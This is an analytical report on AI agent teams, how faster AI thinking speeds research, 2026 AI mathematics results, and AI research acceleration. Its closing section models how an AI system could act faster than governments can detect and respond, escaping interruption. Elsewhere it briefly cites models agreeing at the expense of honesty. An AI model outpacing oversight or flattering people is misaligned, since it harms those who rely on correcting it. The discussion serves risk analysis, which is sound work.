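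These questions suit a single agent because one context easily holds all the material. For such work, a developer may be able to give all the team's roles to one agent. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, rewrote three small teams as single agents. Each team member became a "skill", a written description of a job and how to do it, and one call to the model then did all the jobs in order. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut token use by 54% and waiting time by about half. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts. Both versions scored 100% on the third test, programming, but it checked only that the code was valid Python, not that it worked.

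Li also says a single agent can replace a team only if the team's members are copies of one model, they see the same history, and their work can be put in order without losing anything. A single agent can't exactly reproduce a team whose members need to answer independently, keep private information or argue for opposite sides. It also has trouble choosing among too many skills. In tests with 5 to 200 skills, the choice was reliable up to a certain number and much worse beyond it, especially when the skills were similar. Sorting the skills into categories helped.

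### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of tasks. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Single agents and teams both averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The nine models came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5. Unlike the questions above, every task required the agents to act, look at the result and decide what to do next.

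The table shows average success rates for one agent, a team whose coordinator assigns and checks the work, and a team whose members never communicate.

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |
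| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Kim and colleagues report each team's gain or loss as a percentage of the single agent's score. The results range from +80.8% for coordinated teams in financial analysis to −70.0% for teams in Minecraft whose members did not communicate, with an average of −0.3% over all tasks and team designs. Teams whose members debated did somewhat better than coordinated teams at web research, where they scored 35%, and at office work, where they scored 66%.

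The records of individual attempts explain the extremes. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team had one member research the recipe and another check the inventory, but the recipe took one look-up and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third member did necessary work. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations, without waiting for one another. Kim and colleagues gave the two tasks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 for finance and 0.42 for Minecraft, but only the finance work could be usefully divided.

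The fixed budget hurt the larger teams. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task, so it could spend about 670 tokens on each. Coordinated teams took 27.7 turns in total, which left about 170 tokens per turn, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct discussion had about 110. Kim and colleagues fit the number of turns for n agents with

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives 157 turns for ten agents, or about 30 tokens each. They conclude that the quality of reasoning falls sharply beyond three or four agents. That is a reasonable conclusion for a budget of 4,800 tokens. It does not apply to a developer who can give every new agent a full budget of its own.

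Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams that did not communicate and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused within an attempt, not the increase in failed tasks. Single agents already failed more than half the tasks, so the number of failures could not have doubled. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The error growth figures also did not help predict scores once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures of coordination.

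Checking does seem to matter, though. The silent teams were an extreme case because a program joined their answers together without comparing them. Coordinators were particularly good at preventing agents from forgetting something they had already established. Single agents made this mistake in 16% to 25% of cases and coordinated teams in 8%. We would expect a team to help here if single agents use their own context poorly.

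### How well can anyone predict this?

Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict scores from the model, the task and the team. It has 20 parameters and accounts for 37.3% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A version with only four parameters, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36.0%, so the detailed measurements of messages, overhead and errors add very little predictive accuracy. The full formula picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, but those came from the same six sets of tasks used to fit it. It had trouble predicting success rates on a set of tasks that the researchers left out entirely.

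The paper's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve, and it fitted 94% of the cases in the two programming sets. But the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The term that passes the strictest test shows only that all designs do better on tasks where single agents do well. The term for extra agents becoming less useful does not pass that test. With six kinds of task, it is also hard to tell whether a high starting score or a task that can't be divided is responsible. Debating teams improved on single agents at office work, even though the single agents already scored 63%.

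The models in these comparisons are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. Kim and colleagues checked the formula on newer models and found that its errors for teams averaged about 6 percentage points, but this check covered only web research. Stronger models might gain less from teams because they rarely need help, or more because they delegate and summarise better, and we can't tell which from results on 2025 models.

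### Teams and the clock

Tests that give a team and a single agent equal token budgets don't account for the main reason to divide work, which is to finish sooner. Four agents may use more tokens than one and still finish in half the time.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) directly measured how long teams of one to five agents took to complete 20 programming subtasks, such as the parts of a mathematics library. They compared the speedup with the limit from Amdahl's law. Each team used copies of a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In the parallel version, 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent; in the mixed version, ten were; and in the serial version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, so the agents did not have to negotiate.

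| Version | Share that can be divided | Limit for five agents | Exponent λ at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.9 | 3.6 times | 0.79 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 1.7 times | 0.32 |
| Serial | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 0.11 |

The speedups followed the predicted order, with parallel work gaining the most from extra agents and serial work gaining almost nothing. The typical speedup on parallel work was still only 2.19, clearly below the limits, which run from 1.8 for two agents to 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not reliably below the limit, so AI agents can come close to the best possible speedup, at least in small teams with a ready-made plan. No single parallelisation exponent can describe AI teams, because the same five agents have an exponent of at most 0.79 on one task and at most 0.11 on another (last column).

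In a second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues gave the agents no ready-made plan and let them choose their own subtasks. The teams then had the same kinds of problems as networks of computers, including conflicting changes to shared work, time lost on messages and waits for slow members. A coordinator can prevent many of the conflicts by letting only one agent change a file at a time. But if the coordinator hands out the work in advance, one slow agent delays everyone. If each agent has a 10% chance of getting stuck, the chance that at least one agent in a team of five gets stuck is 41%.

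### Copies of one model

A team of copies of one AI lies somewhere between a single mind and a group of people. Its members think separately, but they can share skills in ways that people can't. A developer who writes a better set of instructions can give it to every copy at once. In the middle of one project, OpenAI replaced the model behind its agents with a further trained version, which gave all of them the extra training without stopping work.

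A developer can also fork a context, which means starting several copies of an agent from everything it has read and worked out so far. Each copy can then pursue a different idea. Yudkowsky pointed out that the crowd that played Kasparov could not do this. Combining what the copies find is harder, because after the fork each copy has its own history. If a hundred copies each write 10,000 tokens, they produce a million tokens, enough to fill a large context window. That work has to be summarised, and by the data processing inequality, a summary can lose information about what the copies found but cannot add any.

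Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a standard formula for the value of averaging N estimates whose errors are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, they are worth as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ at 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent estimators and a thousand are worth five. However many copies the developer adds, their value never passes 1/ρ. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real value will differ from one kind of question to another. Nor can voting correct a misconception that most copies share.

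Discussion may not expose the misconception either, because the copies may give in to each other too easily even though they don't compete for status. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite research in which language models, trained to be helpful, were often agreeable at the expense of honesty, which can suppress useful disagreement.

The obvious remedy is to mix different models. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) go further and argue that deep breakthroughs should come from groups of AI agents with different ways of thinking, not from single agents. They base this on formal results about complex systems and on studies of organisations and science. So far, a small experiment on mixed teams by Kim and colleagues gives the claim little support. In web research, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the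 stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. But several of these teams paired strong models with weak ones, and finding facts on the web may not reward originality.

An outside check is a more dependable remedy where one exists. A thousand copies may all accept a false proof, but a program such as Lean, which checks every logical step, will reject it. Copies are therefore most useful for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

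### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026 OpenAI used a very large team of agents on a problem of this kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. This question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The agents proved that the flow can break down in this way when a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest.

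OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, using an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, first solved an easier problem by showing that flows can also break down under the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

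OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. One group had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

The often repeated figure of 10,000 agents refers to the winning group, which OpenAI says had "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents". Agents could send messages only within their own group. To share results between groups, the company used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others, including the winning group. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared the process to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". Irina Krush did similar work when she collected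 the crowd's analysis against Kasparov. People also decided which problem to concentrate on, so the agents did not organise the whole effort themselves.

The agents in the Navier–Stokes work wrote about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. They mostly worked alone and reported occasionally, writing an average of about 48,000 tokens, or the equivalent of about 36,000 words, for each message.

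A group of 10,000 agents has almost 50 million possible pairs, so with only 2.7 million messages, most pairs never exchanged one unless messages went to many agents at once. If every agent had read every message, at 100 tokens each, it would have taken in 270 million tokens, enough to fill 270 context windows of a million tokens. OpenAI's account does not explain how agents chose whom to write to, or how much work they duplicated.

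A single agent could not have done the same amount of work in the same time. 130 billion tokens in 88 hours is about 410,000 tokens per second, far more than any current model can write. At 50 tokens per second, a single agent would have needed 82 years. Much of the work was presumably dead ends and repetition, some of which a single agent might have avoided. But even if 99% of the tokens were unnecessary, it would have had to write about 4,100 tokens per second, more than Davies and colleagues expect from better memory and chip designs.

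This makes the run a strong example of a large team doing something that one current AI mind could not do as quickly. It is much weaker evidence about the best team size. OpenAI did not report a run in which a hundred agents tried Navier–Stokes with the same model and more time. The model also improved during the run, and the agents already had the Euler proof when they started the main effort, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the additional 9,900 agents.

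They were also expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

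The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their version needed a force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to remove that defect. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already done this for the Euler equations, after almost a year of work with several AI models. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about their progress. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's models benefited from the drafts the two had typed into its products. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use helped improve its models.

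The rumour itself may have been valuable, since a few words were enough to prompt OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on problems no one else had solved. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw alone can now be enough for someone to set agents searching for it.

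## How much faster thinking helps when experiments take time

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes never had to wait for anything slower than a computer program. Most research includes other kinds of waiting, such as waiting for cells to grow, patients to recover or a turn on a telescope. Faster thinking doesn't shorten these waits directly, so its value depends on how much of a project's time they take up.

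### The thinking share

Let f be the share of a project's elapsed time in which the next step is waiting for somebody to think. The rest goes on experiments, building and deliveries. If a mind thinks k times as fast as the people it replaces, and nothing else about the project changes, the speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking in the place of the work that people can share.

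| Thinking share f | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 50 times as fast | No limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

A two-year project that is half thinking still takes just over a year if the thinking is done 50 times as fast. If the project is 95% thinking, it takes about seven weeks. Only thinking that holds up the next step counts towards these shares. If a biologist reads papers while cells grow, reading them faster would not bring the result forward.

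Thinking also takes up a smaller share of a project's time as the mind gets faster. In the seven-week project, it takes up only about 28%. Doubling the mind's speed again would save about a week, while doubling the speed of the experiments would save two and a half weeks.

### Using extra thought to save experiments

A fast mind would probably run different experiments from a slow one, because thinking takes it less time, but the formula assumes that both would run the same ones. A person gains from an extra week of planning only if it saves more than a week of experiments. A mind 50 times as fast does the same planning in under four hours, so it gains even if the plan saves only half a day.

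Suppose the fast mind does m times as much thinking as a person would, and this cuts the time spent on experiments to a fraction e of what it was. Then

S = 1 / ((1 − f)e + fm/k)

If thinking takes half of a project's time and experiments take the other half, a mind that thinks 50 times as fast finishes the project about twice as fast. If it also does five times as much thinking, and this removes 60% of the experiment time, it finishes four times as fast. The gain from extra thinking depends on how much experiment time it removes, and nobody has a general estimate of that.

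Better planning can reduce the number of experiments needed, but the remaining experiments still take time. For example, a chemist might know that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain microbe, with each test taking a month. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 512 months on average, or 43 years. If the chemist instead mixes half of the compounds, tests the mixture, and keeps halving whichever group contains the effective compound, finding it takes ten tests, or ten months.

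A cleverer plan takes one month. The chemist numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests run at the same time, and the results, written as ones and zeros, give the compound's number.

Further thought can't reduce the number of tests below ten. Each test has two possible results, so it provides at most one bit, and picking one compound out of 1,024 takes ten bits. In general, if each experiment has r possible results, telling N possibilities apart with certainty takes at least log N / log r experiments. A mind can do better only if it already knows something that rules some possibilities out. The example also assumes that the compounds don't interfere with one another. Chemists already use tricks of this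 kind, so a fast mind would have a smaller advantage over them than over someone who tests one compound at a time.

Simulation is another way to reduce the number of experiments. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, could predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes or hours, where a laboratory might need months to measure one. But DeepMind had trained it on well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about half a century. AlphaFold has not led to molecular nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule), which Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 might follow very soon if thought alone could solve protein structure prediction. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is far from the general superintelligence he had in mind, but it shows that removing one kind of experiment can leave many others to do.

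*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that simulation will fail for most practical skills. AI systems become good at what they can practise, Reed says, but for most jobs there are no records of people doing the work, only of people writing about it. He compares this with trying to learn chess from commentary instead of from games. An AI company can't fill the gap by simulating customers either, because customers reveal their preferences only when they choose, a point close to Hayek's argument about prices. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed also points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known software test, so an AI system that practised against the graders would partly learn the wrong thing.

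Reed calls the part about simulation speculative. This criticism is convincing for business, war and politics, where the outcome depends on what other people decide to do. It is weaker for chemistry and much of physics, where scientists know the basic laws and mainly lack the computing power to work out their consequences.

### Telescopes, closed laboratories and slow instruments

Yudkowsky discusses the problem of slow equipment in a series of points and replies, beginning with a contrast between telescopes that astronomers book around the clock and laboratories that close at night.

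If a laboratory uses its equipment for a fraction u of the week, faster researchers can multiply its output of experiments by at most 1/u, because the equipment is then always busy. A laboratory that opens for 50 of the week's 168 hours, and uses its main instrument for half of them, has a u of about 0.15, so it could run almost seven times as many experiments. A fully booked telescope has a u of 1 and could run no more than it does now. The fact that a laboratory closes at night is therefore good evidence that it could run several times as many experiments, but not fifty times as many. Some laboratories are also still in use when closed, because incubators and long chemical reactions run overnight.

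Yudkowsky also argues that nobody has had much reason to build faster instruments while slow human brains set the pace, and that investors would fund them once instruments became the limit. But he grants that people can't build a new instrument as quickly as an AI system can rewrite a program. He compares this delay to the small share of neutrons that a nuclear reactor releases late, which keeps the reaction slow enough for operators to control.

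He then replies that a fast mind today would start with enormous amounts of data that people had gathered and only partly used. It could also order custom proteins from laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours even in 2013. He pictures a fast civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, working out the quickest route to better tools. The wait might feel very long to that civilisation but might not seem long to people outside.

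A 72-hour wait is like 150 days for a mind 50 times as fast as a person, and like 8,200 years for one a million times as fast. But an experiment takes the same calendar time for a fast mind as for a group of people, so the number of rounds matters more than how long each wait feels. If a new tool takes 100 rounds of ordering a protein, testing it and designing the next, and each round takes ten days of delivery and testing, the work takes almost three years at any speed of thought. To finish sooner, a fast mind has to find a plan with fewer rounds, as the chemist did with the ten mixtures, and it can't always know in advance which plan will work.

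### Mathematics and cryptography

Yudkowsky's example of the opposite extreme is theoretical mathematics, where only the researchers' speed of thought limits progress. The thinking share there is close to 1. It is also high in cryptography, where finding a flaw in a published scheme takes no laboratory. Speed should matter in these fields if it matters anywhere, and AI systems produced remarkable results in mathematics in 2026.

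The best known is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had also worked on the Euler equations, released a proof he found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct and that it proves the right statement.

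Alpöge contributed a great deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he had the pair combining two ideas from a simpler setting and steered them to the right place to apply them. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) stresses the months of expert guidance and the help from Mathlib, a library that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built over several years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts this proof with other recent AI results, which seem to have needed less from the person in charge.

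The timeline in Alpöge's letter covers 41 days, from a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October to the proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November. At 12 tokens per line, which is a guess, 17 million lines come to about 200 million tokens. A single instance writing 50 tokens per second would need 47 days to write them once, so several instances probably worked at the same time, or ran faster than usual. A person writing 100 lines a day would need 465 years.

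Automatic checking was just as important. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician 68 years to read at ten pages a day. Without Lean, human checking would have taken up most of the project's time, and faster thinking by the AI would have done little to shorten the project.

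On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those readers may have looked only for faults, while the expert was also trying to understand the argument. But finding problems in hours rather than months is very useful to someone deciding whether to build on a result.

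Another of the year's results concerns a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about quantum computers. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial takes only 0s and 1s as inputs, always has a value between 0 and 1, and varies by a reasonable amount, then at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The threshold for "noticeable" depends on the polynomial's degree, not on its number of inputs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the result rules out certain very large quantum speedups on random inputs, which most experts had not expected to exist. He had written about an attempted proof in 2019 that turned out to be wrong.

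PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced the proof on 6 November. PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a start-up whose research system ran several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run and then improved it twice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), a Chinese news report. The AI wrote the mathematical statements, the draft paper and the Lean proof. David Turturean of PSI built the system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it. Four researchers at Stanford had already solved a special case and are now preparing a simpler account for specialists.

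Fast thinkers have a similar opportunity in cryptography. Before a new method of signing digital documents becomes a standard, experts spend years looking for attacks on it, and they need little more than its published description and a computer. Cryptographers measure a method's strength in bits. An attack that halves a strength of 128 bits reduces the work of breaking the method from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

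### Was it speed or quality?

Dividing the time a problem was open by the time the AI took is a poor way to measure the AI's speed advantage, because a problem's age mostly reflects how long people lacked the right idea. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture stood for about 18 years, some 2,200 times as long as PSI's three-day run. But nobody had worked on it continuously for 18 years, and the field had learned a good deal in the meantime, including the Stanford group's special case.

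If one instance of the system wrote 20 times as fast as people talk, three full days of its work would correspond to 1,440 hours at a human pace, or 36 working weeks. Many able researchers have spent that long on a famous problem without solving it. Speed therefore explains why the proof took three days instead of most of a year, but the system also needed good ideas, many parallel attempts, or both to find a proof at all.

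A result's cost can help show whether it relied on parallel attempts. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a signature method in 60 hours, for $100,000. One instance writing 50 tokens per second for 60 hours produces 10.8 million tokens, which would cost about $540 at $50 per million. Rereading long contexts also costs money, but it is unlikely to explain a bill almost 200 times as large. Many copies probably worked at once, so the 60 hours would be weak evidence of what serial speed alone can do.

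The Riemann proof offers a rough test of how much speed helps, because Claude had tried before. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. A proof existed three months later. AI models became perhaps 30% faster that autumn, but that can't account for the difference. Better models, Alpöge's guidance, OpenAI's October result and a longer effort are all more likely explanations.

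The successes people hear about may be unrepresentative, because an AI system may solve the famous problems that happen to suit it. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This removes much of the worry about selection within mathematics. Marcus doubts that such results carry over to less exact fields, few of which have anything like Lean. Williams thinks it possible that they don't, but also possible that progress towards superintelligence will be rapid. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. But testing an idea about AI can take weeks on thousands of chips, while Lean users could check even this enormous proof within a day.

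### Three imagined companies

AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory science. Researchers think up a change to a model, write the code, and train a model to see whether the change helps. Training takes computing power and time, and companies never have as much computing power as they would like. The effect of speeding up researchers matters more here than in most fields, because better AI could speed them up further.

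Greenblatt and Lifland compare AutomatedCorp, their company of fast AI researchers, with two others. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has fewer people, no one above the usual standard and far less time, but the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
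| Ability | No better than today's median | As today | All world-class |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, he argues, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar gain of at least ten times, and his best guess is about 20. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops helping at just the level today's companies have.

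Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as much computing power. They could make the same comparison, and their step up to automation would be much like the human step up from SlowCorp. Unless people have special evidence about their own position, they should expect the same gain from automation as the aliens.

He considers several reasons why the steps might differ. Extra workers help less as a company grows, so he made the increase in staff much larger than the decrease. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger, five times as many people and 50 times as many both give a gain of a little over threefold. People also need a while to get started, which makes a week awkwardly short, so he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead. The best few researchers may matter far more than the rest, in which case making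 everyone as good as them adds less than it seems to.

A more serious objection is that a company needs labour and computing power together. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps on the same land. Greenblatt replies that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without the field getting stuck, so progress can't depend on a very precise balance between labour and computing. But that growth was gradual, and researchers changed their methods along the way. A company that suddenly became SlowCorp would struggle partly because its usual training runs take longer than a week. A SlowCorp that had always worked this way would have found other methods, and the comparison with it would look less dramatic.

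The dispute depends on whether experiments are fixed or better thinking can always get more out of the same chips. The thinking-share formula treats experiments as fixed. If half of a company's elapsed time is thinking, making its researchers 50 times slower makes each project take 25.5 times as long, but making them 50 times faster speeds projects up only 1.96 times. The alternative is that progress grows as a power of thinking speed k, such as k^0.6, which assumes that better thinking can always get more out of the same chips. A 50-fold change in thinking speed then changes progress by a factor of about 10 in either direction.

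The formula also suggests an answer to the alien argument. For aliens who think 50 times more slowly than researchers at this company, thinking would take up 98% of a project's time. They would be right to expect a large gain from faster researchers, but their forecast wouldn't apply to the company. A company can check its own situation by recording how long its projects wait for people and how long they wait for chips. Greenblatt allows that such detailed knowledge could break the symmetry, but he doubts that anyone can work it out reliably without experiments that vary the amount of labour. His doubt is reasonable, because waiting times under today's habits don't show how much less computing a cleverer researcher might need.

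### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) put a similar scenario to five people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Every employee would get 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much mental work in all. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. The five thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed their uncertainty.

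If thinking becomes 30 times as fast, an overall speedup of 2 implies that thinking originally took 52% of the time, and a speedup of 20 implies 98%. The range therefore fits both a field that spends about half its time waiting for chips and one that hardly waits. The interviews took place in March 2024 with a tiny sample. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so the reasons the researchers gave are more useful than their estimates.

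The researchers said that small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to write the code, so faster coding would allow many more of them, while large experiments are limited mostly by chips. It is uncertain whether small experiments can replace large ones, because some methods work only at scale. For example, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 but might do nothing for GPT-1. The researchers disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought that many people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI researchers could gain a lot by finding more of them.

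Computing power could be scarce at AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the company has ten million H100s and uses a fifth of them to run its 200,000 researchers, which leaves at most 40 chips for each researcher's experiments. They suggest that training a model about as good as GPT-4 might by then take 15,000 chip-hours, so a researcher with 40 chips would need almost 16 days. To someone thinking 50 times as fast as a person, this is like waiting more than two years. An experiment a thousandth of the size would take 22 minutes, which is like waiting 19 hours.

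Such researchers would probably plan very carefully, test most ideas on tiny models and pool their chips for the few large runs worth doing. They would also look for improvements that need little computing, such as better instructions for models or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). A gain well above 2 therefore seems likely if the AI researchers are as good as the best people, but a gain near 50 would require experiments to become almost unnecessary.

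The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research at one company, and it brought its forecasts forward mainly for that reason. Faster coding alone speeds up a project only modestly. If coding takes up 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project runs about 1.4 times as fast.

The same goes for time saved on other tasks. If AI lets a scientist do in 38 hours what used to take 45, that scientist can do about 1.2 times as much in the same time. We would expect backlogs of untested hypotheses to grow if AI speeds up thinking more than testing.

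### Drug trials

Medical experiments are among the slowest. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but still had to test it in patients. Suppose finding a drug usually takes four years and testing it in people takes eight. If AI cut the search to a month, the total would fall from twelve years to about eight, a speedup of about 1.5 times.

Thinking can still shorten a trial by improving its design. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about

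n = 16(σ/δ)²

patients in each, where δ is the difference the researchers hope to detect and σ is how much patients vary. If δ is a quarter of σ, the trial needs 512 patients in all. At ten new patients a week, recruiting them takes 51 weeks, and following the last one for a year brings the total to 103. If somebody finds a measurement with half as much variation, 128 patients are enough, recruitment takes 13 weeks, and the trial ends after 65. The year of treatment stays the same.

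Researchers can sometimes shorten that year too by measuring an early sign of success. In the 1990s, regulators began to approve HIV drugs based on the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to count deaths. But an early sign can mislead. In 1989, a large trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack made patients more likely to die. Doctors had good reasons to expect fewer deaths, and more reasoning from the same facts might only have made them more confident.

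A fast mind could probably help most by choosing better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If better choices raised this to three in ten, trials using the same hospitals and volunteers would yield three times as many new medicines, although each would still take years. Hiring more people with good AI tools could bring much of the same benefit, because teams can study different drugs at the same time.

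## Whether human institutions can respond in time

Slow trials and deliveries limit a fast mind, but human institutions are slow too. A government has far more people, money and equipment than any AI system, yet these don't help until someone notices a problem and decides what to do. Speed matters to catastrophic risk mainly because of this delay. Yudkowsky writes that individuals react in seconds or minutes, while governments take weeks or months. An AI system that could notice, decide and act within those weeks might never face most of a government's resources.

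An institution's response time is roughly

R = detection + reporting + agreement + action

If a system finishes an action in less time than R, the institution can't interrupt it. The institution can still repair the damage or punish somebody afterwards, so the argument is strongest for harm that nobody can undo.

A single mind saves time because it doesn't have to report to itself or persuade itself to act. An official can react faster than her ministry for the same reason, since messages within the ministry have to pass up a hierarchy. A team of AI agents that exchange messages would lose some of this advantage.

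Delay does the most harm when the problem is growing. Something that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) during a response that takes R days. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its neutron output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes, growing about 16,000 times over 14 doublings. If the reactor had been slightly more reactive, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same growth would then have taken 1.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to move a control rod. Fermi was safe because he had worked out in advance how the reactor would behave.

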